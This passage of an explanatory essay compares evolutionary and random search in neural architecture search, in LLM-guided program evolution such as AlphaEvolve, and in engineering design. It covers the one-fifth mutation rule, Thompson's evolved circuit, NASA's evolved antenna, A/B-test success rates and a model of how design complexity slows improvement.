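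Similar cells also tend to have similar scores. Ying and colleagues found that accuracies remained correlated up to a distance of about six edits, where an edit changes one operation or adds or removes one connection. Only about one description in 50,000 was of a top design, but 35% of descriptions lay within six edits of one. A search that keeps improvements can therefore often move towards a top design even when it starts several edits away.

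In 500 simulated searches using the table, evolution with the age rule overtook random search after about 25 architectures. It reached random search's final result about five times faster and kept improving. It also beat a version that removed the worst member instead of the oldest. Selection helped, but because most candidates were above 90%, even a perfect search could gain only about four points over a typical one.

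### Hill-climbing and false peaks

A search may not need a population to get this benefit. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, tested hill-climbing. In its basic form, this method trains every architecture one edit away from the current one and moves to the best. If none of them is better than the current one, it starts again from a different architecture.

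They examined a smaller table of 15,625 architectures, each with 24 neighbours. If scores were completely random, one architecture in 25 would be a local optimum, or 625 in all. The real landscape was much smoother:

| Score used for each architecture | Local optima | Starting points that led to the best architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
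| A random number | 616 | 0.7% |

More than half of the local optima in the single-run scores therefore seem to come from noise. An architecture can look like a local optimum because its run scored unusually high, or because a better neighbour's run scored unusually low.

When noise in the scores was averaged out, hill-climbing beat age-based evolution, random search and two more complex methods on NAS-Bench-101 and on a much larger benchmark. Each method could evaluate 300 architectures. The averaged scores came from existing data, but in a real search, training every architecture three times would triple the compute needed for training.

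Hill-climbing's success suggests that populations and age rules matter less when scores are reliable. It isn't evidence against accumulating improvements, because hill-climbing still makes small changes and keeps the best ones.

### When good candidates are rare

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of the expert help. It searched for whole learning algorithms, written as short programs that set up a memory, make predictions and learn from examples. The programs could use 65 basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made network layers and no instruction for computing a gradient. Every program in the starting population was empty. Mutations inserted or deleted an instruction, altered part of one, or replaced a whole section of the program at random. The search again removed the oldest member of the population at each step.

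In this space, a good program for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². The fastest searches tested 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At that rate, random search on one core would take about three years, on average, to find such a program.

Evolution found programs that were simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. On image tasks, it then found programs that outperformed such networks, using techniques such as averaging the weights over time. Random search could not make enough progress.

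The researchers still had to choose the instructions, provide small practice tasks and write software that avoided testing equivalent programs twice. The score also gave partial credit, so selection could favor a program only slightly better than guessing. The choice of search method mattered a great deal in *AutoML-Zero*, whereas Real and colleagues argue that it mattered little in earlier search spaces because they were so full of good solutions.

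### Architecture search in 2026

Those comparisons are now six to eight years old, and many newer searches replace random mutation with changes chosen by a language model. Both *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) and *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) apply this approach to neural networks, the second to networks whose units communicate in brief pulses.

*AutoMem* (2026) uses evolution to design memory systems for AI agents, which determine how an agent stores and retrieves information. On GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, the agent scored 65.0% without a memory system, 69.7% with the best of ten random designs, and 71.5% after five rounds of evolution. The evolutionary run processed 55% as much text as the random search. Most of the random designs made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory system, so good designs seem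 to be scarcer here than among the image-recognition cells.

However, the lead of 1.8 points over the best random design is small. On GAIA's public set of 165 questions, it would amount to three questions.

A single run is also weak evidence about a search method. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), researchers usually run evolutionary searches with language models once, or at most three times, and rank the methods at a single budget. A budget of 100 proposals allows one run of 100 rounds or ten runs of ten rounds, and which method does better may depend on that choice. Li and Talwalkar raised similar concerns about unrepeated searches in 2019.

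### Do architecture changes follow a biological pattern?

Ablations, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a network and measure the effect on performance, offer another way to count harmful changes. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compiles 935 ablations from 161 papers. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% did harm, 19% were neutral and 13% helped. Changes to settings did harm less often (51%) and were neutral more often (32%).

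Spiro argues that these effects have the same statistical shape as those of mutations in living things. In his biological data, only 1% to 6% of mutations help, and he takes the higher share for networks as a measure of the advantage of directed over blind search.

But the ablations are not a random sample of possible changes. Designers included the components because they expected them to help, and usually published the design because it worked, so removing one should often do harm, whatever process produced the network. Researchers also tend to run ablations to show that a part is necessary, so a removal that helps is more likely to be a surprise than a success of directed search. They can also leave out ablations that make their design look bad, which further biases the published results.

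The 13% figure may not be reliable either. None of the 140 ablations that Spiro collected by hand helped, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. He attributes the difference to the hand-collected cases all being removals, while the others included substitutions. But then the roughly 74 helpful removals must all be among the 428 removals that the language model extracted, so even among removals alone, 17% of the extracted cases helped, compared with none of the hand-collected ones.

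Errors in extraction could explain some of the gap. Spiro's formula subtracts the original network's result from the altered network's. For a measure such as error rate, where lower is better, this would count harm as improvement unless the extraction reversed the sign. He also gives no cut-off for calling an effect neutral, and the choice of cut-off could move many small effects from one category to another.

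The match with biology is weaker still. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of his eight biological data sets. For the other six, including fruit flies and yeast, he generated artificial samples from published summary figures. Fruit flies and yeast gave the closest matches in shape, after he rescaled the data to remove differences in average and spread, but a virus that infects bacteria gave the closest match in the shares of harmful, neutral and helpful changes. He describes one shape measure, 0.65 for networks, as within the biological range, although he gives that range as 0.2 to 0.6.

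Spiro acknowledges that any modular system, such as an airliner or a large program, might show a similar pattern. He therefore also relies on other parallels, such as 14 features that were each invented three to five times by separate research groups. But he concedes that researchers read one another's work, so these inventions may not have been independent. A better test of the harm rate would use a complete table such as NAS-Bench-101, which includes edits that no researcher would have made or published.

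## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

In *AutoML-Zero*, evolution had to test enormous numbers of programs because random edits rarely produced a useful one. Since 2023, many program searches have used a language model to write the edits instead. The model was trained on large amounts of human-written code, so its proposals usually run and often make sense. They also reflect the model's learned biases, which random mutation doesn't have.

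### The loop

Two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, established this kind of search. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, break it into five steps:

1. Pick a parent from a database of scored programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Put them all into a prompt.
3. Have the language model write a changed version of the parent.
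4. Run the offspring through an evaluator, which gives it a score.
5. Store the offspring and its score in the database, then return to step 1.

A person supplies the starting program and the evaluator. Most of these systems keep several databases of programs, which evolve separately except for occasional exchanges, so that one program's descendants don't replace all the others.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch could evolve a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from its model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands. FunSearch gained nothing from a larger language model, while AlphaEvolve did better as its model improved. Other groups have since released similar open systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

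### A result that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices, and using it twice brings the 4 × 4 case down to 49.

The method also works on larger matrices, by dividing each one into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and then dividing each block in the same way. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of this take (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications needed by a method that uses 49 for each 4 × 4 grid. The saving applies to complex matrices but disappears for real ones, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

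AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by evolving a standard program that uses gradient descent to look for such methods. Selection acted on the program, not directly on the products. The final version took 15 edits, which added random noise to the search and a penalty for numbers that weren't close to a whole or half number.

The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points on matrices of several sizes. It recorded the fewest multiplications the program achieved and how many starting points led to that number, so a program earned partial credit for reaching the same record more reliably. The evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number to make the check exact. A correct 4 × 4 method must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for every combination of an entry from each input matrix and an entry of their product. Novikov and colleagues published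 the method's numbers, so anyone can confirm that they satisfy these equations.

AlphaEvolve was also tried on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### Which parts of the analogy survive

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as an imitation of natural selection in which the model "mutates" programs and the evaluator is the fitness function. But these edits are not blind, because the model can base them on the existing program and its scores. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt contained an image classifier and its scores. The model's output stated that three blocks of layers were too few, added more, and switched to a training method that discourages large weights. The model can also add techniques that no earlier program in the search contained,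 so the offspring inherits from its parent and, indirectly, from the people who wrote the model's training data.

Heredity and selection still operate. The offspring usually keeps much of the parent's code, and scores influence which programs become parents. But as in engineering design, some of the improvement comes from whatever proposes the changes.

A language model's reasons for an edit don't show that the edit works. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) describes a company's system for automating machine learning experiments, which diagnoses a parent program's errors before editing its code. If the parent's model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, for instance, the system may try a stronger penalty on complexity. The new program still has no fitness until it has run, and it doesn't inherit the parent's score by keeping the parent's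 good components.

Another difference from biology is that the prompt can include a record of earlier edits. Usually this is a list of programs and scores, and the model has to infer which change had which effect. Lin and colleagues added a log of which functions each edit had changed and how each measure of performance had moved. They tested this on 12 datasets, with programs that rank documents for a search engine. On ten of the datasets, evolutionary search with the log reached the final score of the search without it after a median of 31 out of 100 rounds. On questions that neither search had used, the programs found with the log scored 7.2% higher on average, although they did worse on three datasets.

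### What the edits do

The final score of a search doesn't show how the search reached it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected the full records of 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs covered four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models, six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

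Another language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type changed numerical settings. Three rarer types were more likely to raise the score:

- Adding or removing an outside software library (104 edits) multiplied the odds of an improvement by 3.6.
- Making the same calculation run faster (464 edits) multiplied them by 1.6.
- Replacing a core part of the algorithm (1,075 edits) multiplied them by 1.55.

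If 20% of other edits helped, these odds would correspond to 47%, 29% and 28%.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from a few kinds of edit that the searches seldom make. The odds support a weaker claim, because they measure how often an edit helps, not how much. Changes to numerical settings were also overrepresented, by a factor of 1.3, among the edits that set a new best score. Library changes, which have the highest odds, were the only type for which the model's labels failed a check against a person's labels.

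The winning program was typically six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems, so about 95 of every 100 edits were on branches that didn't lead to the winner. Short lines of descent are expected in any broad search, so they aren't evidence of waste. If every new program had a parent drawn at random from all the earlier ones, the hundredth would be about five edits from the start on average.

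The searches also kept restoring lines they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. In one run, the search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it once more.

The main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes changes to comments or spacing, and lines that differ from a deleted one only in their numbers. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected, since the number of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing.

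### Tuning and replaying

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from better numbers in an otherwise unchanged program. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned a handful of numerical settings in each, with 24 tests per program. They chose the values with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 programs, the team also compared the tuned score with the best score the whole run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886.

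So on these problems, ordinary tuning could have achieved much of what the later rounds did, with fewer resources. The result doesn't extend to the earlier rounds, because the tuned programs already contained the structural changes from those rounds.

Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replies almost always ran, almost never matched the original program, and typically got 76% of its score. They take this as evidence that the gain is broadly reproducible, but the 76% figure doesn't show how often a repeat would also have improved on the parent program. If the original edit had raised the score from 0.80 to 0.82, a reply with 76% of the new score would have 0.62, well below the parent's score.

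### Scores that don't carry over

A search can improve its score by fitting the particular tests it can access. The programming contests have public tests, which the searches used, and private tests for final judging. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests. Performance improved in 9 cases, fell in 9 despite a higher public score, and didn't change in 12. Some of the falls were only a few rating points, but ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

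In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary search raised the average ranking score by 0.119 on the questions it used for selection and by 0.066 on new ones, so a little over half of the gain carried over.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied searches for designs that combine several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The selected designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 problems used for selection and the 2025 problems used for testing. The 2025 problems may be harder, but the accuracy of a majority vote, which nobody had selected by score, fell by only about 5 points. The vote also beat every design those searches had selected. When the team rescored the designs ten times on the 2024 problems, their accuracy was lower than first reported, which is consistent with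 the searches having partly selected for luck. A search that rescored its most promising designs before choosing one did about as well as a vote over ten answers.

### Edits without selection

A language model's tendency to return to old code doesn't depend on selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, whatever it did to the program's behaviour. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language of commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?".

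Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs in each chain of edits. They also counted the different structures, treating two programs as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as left and right. For comparison, they ran chains with a classical mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen branch of the program with a new random branch.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, they tried 50 wordings of the instruction from three starting programs. In 87% of these chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. The wording made a large difference, as these averages show:

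| Source of the edits | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of a branch | about 270 | 143 |
| Model told to include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model told to make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model told to restructure the program slightly | 44 | 16 |
| Model told to apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Each prompt contained only the current program, so this can happen whenever the model's most likely edit to program A produces B and its most likely edit to B produces A. Random mutation doesn't favour particular edits, so it seldom returns to the previous program.

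Part of the gap comes from the instructions. The random mutation could replace a large part of the program, while many of the prompts specified a slight change, and a model that follows such a prompt will keep most of the structure. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs and one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. These comparisons used only one chain per prompt. Reasoning increased variety in both models that the team tested with and without it, so stronger reasoning models may repeat themselves less.

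Most of the structures that random mutation produced may have been useless, but a lack of variety makes neutral drift less useful as a way past an obstacle. A model that keeps producing the same few programs will explore much less of the neutral region. Full search systems counteract this with separate populations, and some reject programs that are too similar to earlier ones. Gurkan and colleagues didn't test whether these measures, or selection itself, are enough to overcome the model's tendency to produce the same programs.

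### Searches that don't select parents

If a language model's proposals are good enough, selecting parents may add little. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two simple methods. Repeated sampling asks the model for many separate programs. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and each new prompt contains a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors. Both methods choose the best program at the end, but neither favours high-scoring programs as parents.

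The table shows how often each method matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system under the same limit on money, time or number of programs.

| Task | Evolutionary system | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimization problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

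Sequential sampling was the better of the two overall, especially in the machine learning competitions, so showing the model earlier programs seems to help even when they aren't chosen for their scores. In biological terms, this is heredity with very weak selection, because a program only has to run to become a parent.

Much of the improvement can also happen while a program runs. For example, a program that packs circles into a square may try thousands of arrangements and return the best one. A search can benefit from this even if it doesn't accumulate improvements from one program to the next.

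These results don't show that selection is useless. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and ShinkaEvolve did better on some problems. AlphaEvolve's published results also matched or beat those of sequential sampling on most of the nine. The gap was largest on the problem of arranging equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, sequential sampling 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, and any of these advantages could explain the gap. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system using selection matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

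How people posed the problem sometimes mattered more than which search method they used. On one problem in mathematical analysis, all three search methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

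Similarly, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The system's starting point therefore already contains a good deal of design.

### How many proposed edits help?

Pelleriti and colleagues don't report what share of all edits raised the score. The nearest figure comes from GEPA, the only one of the four systems for which they list rejected programs. GEPA accepted 429 of 2,137 programs. If those 429 include the 29 starting programs, it accepted 400 of 2,108 edits, or 19%.

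Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's system can keep an edited program that scores below its parent because the program is simpler or makes different errors. But when the system calculates the success rate for each kind of edit, it counts an edit as a success only if it passes a direct comparison with the parent. Edits that fail a quick preliminary test count as failures. The same experiments could therefore give different success rates, depending on whether one counts programs kept or programs improved.

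GEPA's 19% is higher than the 6.8% of random DNA insertions that helped the ancestral *E. coli*, or the 0.4% of Schulte and colleagues' test-passing mutants that fixed a planted bug, but these figures are not directly comparable. The *E. coli* figure comes from single insertions into one ancestor, while GEPA's combines edits to many parents at different stages of a search. The bug-fixing figure counts only repairs to specific faults that the existing tests had missed. A crude starting program also has far more room for improvement than a working organism, so even random edits might help it fairly often.

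A fair comparison would apply different kinds of edit to the same parents and score the results with the same evaluator. EvoTrace stores the parent programs and what is needed to rerun their evaluators. To measure how much the model's knowledge adds, someone could make random edits to GEPA's parents and count how many GEPA would accept. A success rate for human designers would be comparable only if they started from the same parents and were scored by the same test.

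## Does engineering design work by variation and selection?

Engineers usually have a reason for the changes they make, but since the 1960s some have made changes at random and kept only the ones that worked. Their experiments provide a standard for judging how closely ordinary design resembles evolution.

### A folding plate in a wind tunnel

In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, wanted a way to improve shapes even when nobody could calculate the flow around them. They mounted a plate of six hinged strips in a wind tunnel and searched for the folding with the least drag. They already knew the answer was a flat plate, so they could tell whether a method worked.

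Adjusting one hinge at a time failed, and so did following the gradient, because both methods got stuck at an S-shaped fold, a local optimum. Rechenberg then changed the hinges by small random amounts, measured the drag and kept the new shape only if the drag had fallen. Such a mutation can move several hinges at once, so it can escape a shape that adjusting any single hinge would not improve.

Rechenberg (2000) reports that the plate was practically flat after 300 generations in the first experiment, including about 100 without progress, and after 200 in the others. Critics found the solution too simple, so he changed the direction of the airflow and ran the search again.

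Mutation can also change the number of parts. In TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, the nozzle is made of segments with a limited choice of diameters, and mutation resizes segments and adds or deletes them at random positions.

### How large should a mutation be?

Small mutations often succeed but improve a design only a little, while large ones usually fail. Rechenberg's one-fifth rule adjusts the size of mutations based on their recent success rate. If more than a fifth succeed, the search makes larger mutations, and if fewer succeed, it makes smaller ones.

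Fisher's geometric model shows why this works. Suppose the parent is at distance R from the optimum in n dimensions, and a mutation changes every dimension by a random amount of typical size a. With s = an/R as the scaled mutation size, Fisher's formula puts the chance of success at 1 − Φ(s/2). A mutation with headway u brings the offspring closer to the optimum by about u − na²/(2R). Counting rejected mutations as zero, the average gain is

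(R/n) × [(s/√(2π)) × exp(−s²/8) − (s²/2) × (1 − Φ(s/2))]

*Evolution Strategies under the 1/5 Success Rule* (Agapie, 2022) gives both formulas. The table shows the success rate and the part of the gain in square brackets.

| Scaled mutation size s | Mutations that succeed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.070 |
| 0.84 | 34% | 0.188 |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.202 |
| 1.68 | 20% | 0.188 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.088 |
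| 5 | 0.6% | 0.010 |

Progress is fastest when 27% of mutations succeed. A success rate of one fifth is therefore not the exact optimum, but it suits a search that adjusts its step size by halving it. At a step size of s = 1.68, one fifth of mutations succeed, and halving the step to 0.84 leaves the rate of progress unchanged. Halving any step larger than 1.68 speeds up the search.

The case for doubling the step size is weaker. At the best size, more than a fifth of steps succeed, so the rule doubles the size, and progress drops by about a third until a later check reverses the change. Agapie notes that a version that only shrinks its steps works as well.

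The search needs a rule for adjusting mutation size because the best size shrinks as the parent approaches the optimum. Mutations of a fixed size eventually become too large, and the search stalls. With 100 dimensions and the best mutation size throughout, it takes about 340 mutations to halve the remaining distance to the optimum, however small that distance is.

The best success rate is not always one fifth. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* finds that it is 1/e, or about 37%, on a test problem that scores a string of bits by the number of ones before the first zero. The evolution strategies now used to fine-tune language models don't accept or reject offspring, so they can make progress with a success rate near zero.

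### A factory, a circuit and an antenna

The statistician George Box applied a similar idea to chemical plants while working at Imperial Chemical Industries. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) explained that a shortage of technical staff was holding back improvement, so he wanted the people who ran a plant to experiment during normal production. They change a few settings at a time, by amounts small enough that the plant still makes a usable product. They repeat each combination many times and gradually move the process towards the settings that do best.

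Each setting must be run repeatedly because ordinary variation hides small effects. If the yield typically varies by 1 percentage point from run to run and a new setting raises it by 0.2 points, each setting needs about 200 runs for the gain to be twice its standard error. Box's method includes selection, but the variation follows a plan. Comparing settings on either side of the current one is closer to measuring a slope than to waiting for a helpful random mutation.

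Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex left much more to chance. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal wiring an engineer can change by changing a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone.

McDaniel's slides on the experiment list a population of 50 strings of 1,800 bits each. In each round, a computer loaded every string into the real chip and scored its response to the tones. The best string survived unchanged, and selection, recombination and mutation produced the other 49. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. According to *Evolvable hardware*, the circuit did the task well after about 3,500 rounds. That is about 175,000 tests, and there are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

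The chip ran without a clock, the regular pulse that normally keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. Many cells in the evolved area were unnecessary. But holding a few cells at a constant value made performance worse, even though they had no path to the working part of the circuit. They presumably acted through physical effects that a wiring diagram does not show.

Those effects tied the circuit to its particular chip. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same type, so the same bits may not work on another one. Every string was scored on that one chip, so selection could not penalize designs that relied on its quirks. Scoring each string on several chips would have favoured designs that work on all of them. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* suggests that engineering allowances could make such circuits work across devices and conditions, but its author knew of no mainstream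 use of evolved hardware some 25 years after Thompson's paper.

NASA's evolved antenna worked outside the laboratory. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) presented an early version as a flight prototype in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. The team used two evolutionary searches, both of which tested candidates in simulation. Mutation altered a branching set of instructions for constructing an antenna in one search and a list of numbers in the other.

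The team built the best antenna from each search, and Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. A change of orbit then altered the requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the algorithms needed only minimal changes, and according to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*, the redesign took less than a month. NASA launched the three satellites in March 2006.

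People still chose the antenna's basic form, the simulator and the measure of performance. The evolved antenna beat one contractor's design, but that doesn't show that evolution beats antenna engineers in general. The speed of the redesign may be the more useful result, since the team could change the fitness function and reuse nearly everything else.

### How blind is ordinary design?

Walter Vincenti, an engineer at Stanford University, argued that ordinary engineering also proceeds by variation and selection. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* examines five cases from the history of aeronautics and ends with a variation-selection model of technological innovation, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. He drew on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who described the growth of knowledge as blind variation and selective retention. A trial is blind in this sense if it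 goes beyond what the designer can foresee, even if the designer has thought hard about it.

Vincenti later studied the landing gear of aircraft from around 1930. Designers could make the wheels retract, which reduced drag but added weight and machinery, or leave them fixed under streamlined covers. Jack Northrop stayed with fixed wheels, but retractable ones eventually became standard. In Lienhard's retelling of the study, Northrop's choice was still useful, because developing fixed wheels as far as possible gave engineers a reference for judging retractable ones.

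The main objection to describing engineering design as variation and selection is that designers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. Designers can use theory to rule out a design without testing it. Rechenberg's search needed at least 200 generations to reach the flat plate that the students had expected from the start. Simulation can rule out many more designs before anyone builds them, as it did for NASA's antennas.

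A designer can also accept a temporary loss in performance to reach a better design. A company may spend years on a prototype that performs worse than its current product because it expects the finished version to be better. It is selecting on a forecast instead of present performance, and the forecast may be wrong. A population can cross a fitness valley too, but only if the less fit individuals happen to survive long enough.

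Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation*, drawing on Campbell's work, holds that a designer's expectations come from earlier trial and error, so all foresight must ultimately derive from blind variation and selection. The page presents this as a postulate, and it would be hard to test. Even if it is true, it doesn't make the designer's next proposal blind. An engineer who has learned from other people's tests how air flows over a curved surface can use that knowledge to design a wing that nobody has built. Genetic mutations can't be guided by what happened to unrelated organisms.

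In *Mendel in the C-Suite*, Levinthal (2017) proposes a "Mendelian" executive, who falls between a planner with godlike powers of design and a Darwinian process of random variation and market selection. The name fits because Gregor Mendel chose which pea plants to cross but not what grew from the seeds. How close a designer is to either extreme depends partly on how often their proposals work.

### How often do experts' changes help?

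Internet companies have measured on a large scale how often design changes succeed. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one, then compares the groups on a measure the change was meant to improve. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published success rates, which ranged from about 8% to 33%, with a median of 10%.

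Dmitriev (2016) reports that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft brought a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third did significant harm. Bing (2013), Microsoft's search engine, reported a lower success rate and attributed it to the product already being optimized. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* gives success rates of 15% for Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. It adds that Microsoft raised its rate by doing considerable work to refine ideas before testing them.

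Some of the recorded successes are due to chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work, and the tests detect 80 of them. If 2.5% of the other 900 appear to succeed by chance, that adds about 22 false successes. So about 22% of the apparent improvements would be false, which is the figure GrowthBook gives for companies with a 10% success rate.

Success rates also don't measure how much the successes are worth. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the company hadn't recognized its value until it tested the change.

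If experts succeed only 10% to 33% of the time, blind changes of the same size to the same product would succeed even less often, as long as the experts have some skill. Much smaller blind changes could succeed more often, because tiny random changes help nearly half the time when performance varies smoothly with the design and the design is not yet at an optimum, though the gains may be too small for any test to detect. The experts' success rate also depends on which improvements remain. A team that has already made the obvious ones has to try less certain ones, so its success rate can fall even as its knowledge grows.

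Microsoft's even split between help and harm could reflect either guesswork or skill. On a smooth slope, people with no idea which direction was better would also help and harm about equally often. Near a peak, though, blind changes would mostly do harm, so an even split in a well-tuned product could reflect considerable skill. We can't tell which from the published rates, because nobody ran random changes through the same tests.

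Random edits to the underlying code would probably do much worse than the proposals that reach an A/B test. Most of Schulte and colleagues' random edits failed the programs' tests, whereas a proposal that reaches an A/B test has usually passed basic checks that it works.

The one-fifth rule implies that a company with a 10% success rate should try smaller changes. That advice doesn't apply directly, because the rule assumes random mutations and exact scores. In an A/B test, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many users, so smaller changes may succeed more often without the company being able to detect the improvement.

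### How connections between parts slow improvement

Engineers can limit the harm from a bad change even when they can't predict which changes will be bad. One way is to divide a system into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between them. Modules connect through an interface, the set of features that each side can rely on. The interface between a lamp and a power station, for example, is little more than a type of plug, a voltage and a frequency, so a lamp maker can redesign everything behind the plug without consulting the power company.

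Tests can stop a harmful change from staying in the system, but they don't make a change more likely to help. If 30% of changes do harm and tests catch 90% of those, only 3% of all changes will be harmful and get through. An A/B test on 1% of users also limits the damage while the company finds out whether a change is harmful. This makes a low success rate tolerable, but tests catch only the harm they check for. Thompson's circuit, for example, did well in its test even though it depended on one chip.

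McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled how connections between parts affect the pace of improvement. A technology has n parts, each with its own cost, and a change to any part affects the costs of d parts, including its own. The model repeats these steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d parts that it affects.
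3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old ones.

If a design has one part and all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). Improvements become rarer as the cost falls, because a random draw is less likely to be lower. Connections between parts make improvements even rarer, because several parts have to draw low costs at once. The table assumes each affected part has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum cost.

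| Parts affected by each change (d) | Chance that an attempt lowers the cost | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 times |
| 2 | 2% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.45% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.11% | 16 times |

In the long run, cost is proportional to

t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and equals 1 in the table. The number of parts delays the start of this pattern but doesn't change the exponent. In Orr's calculation, by contrast, having more traits slowed adaptation because every mutation disturbed all of them. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a large system can keep improving at a good rate if each change affects only a few parts. An interface that cut d from 6 to 3 would reduce the increase in attempts needed to halve the cost from 64 times to 8 times.

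When some parts have more connections than others, the long-run rate of improvement depends on the part that improves most slowly. A part can improve through a change to itself or to any other part that affects it, and the easiest route is the change that affects the fewest parts. If even the easiest route for one part affects four, that part will eventually account for most of the cost. The total cost then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly. If several parts are equally slow to improve, the total cost falls more steadily because their improvements average out.

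In many industries, cost falls to about 80% of its previous level each time cumulative production doubles. The model gives about the same figure when γd = 3. But this match is weak support for the model because γ is hard to measure independently and production is only a stand-in for the number of attempts. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing the connections in real technologies with their rates of improvement, but had not done so.

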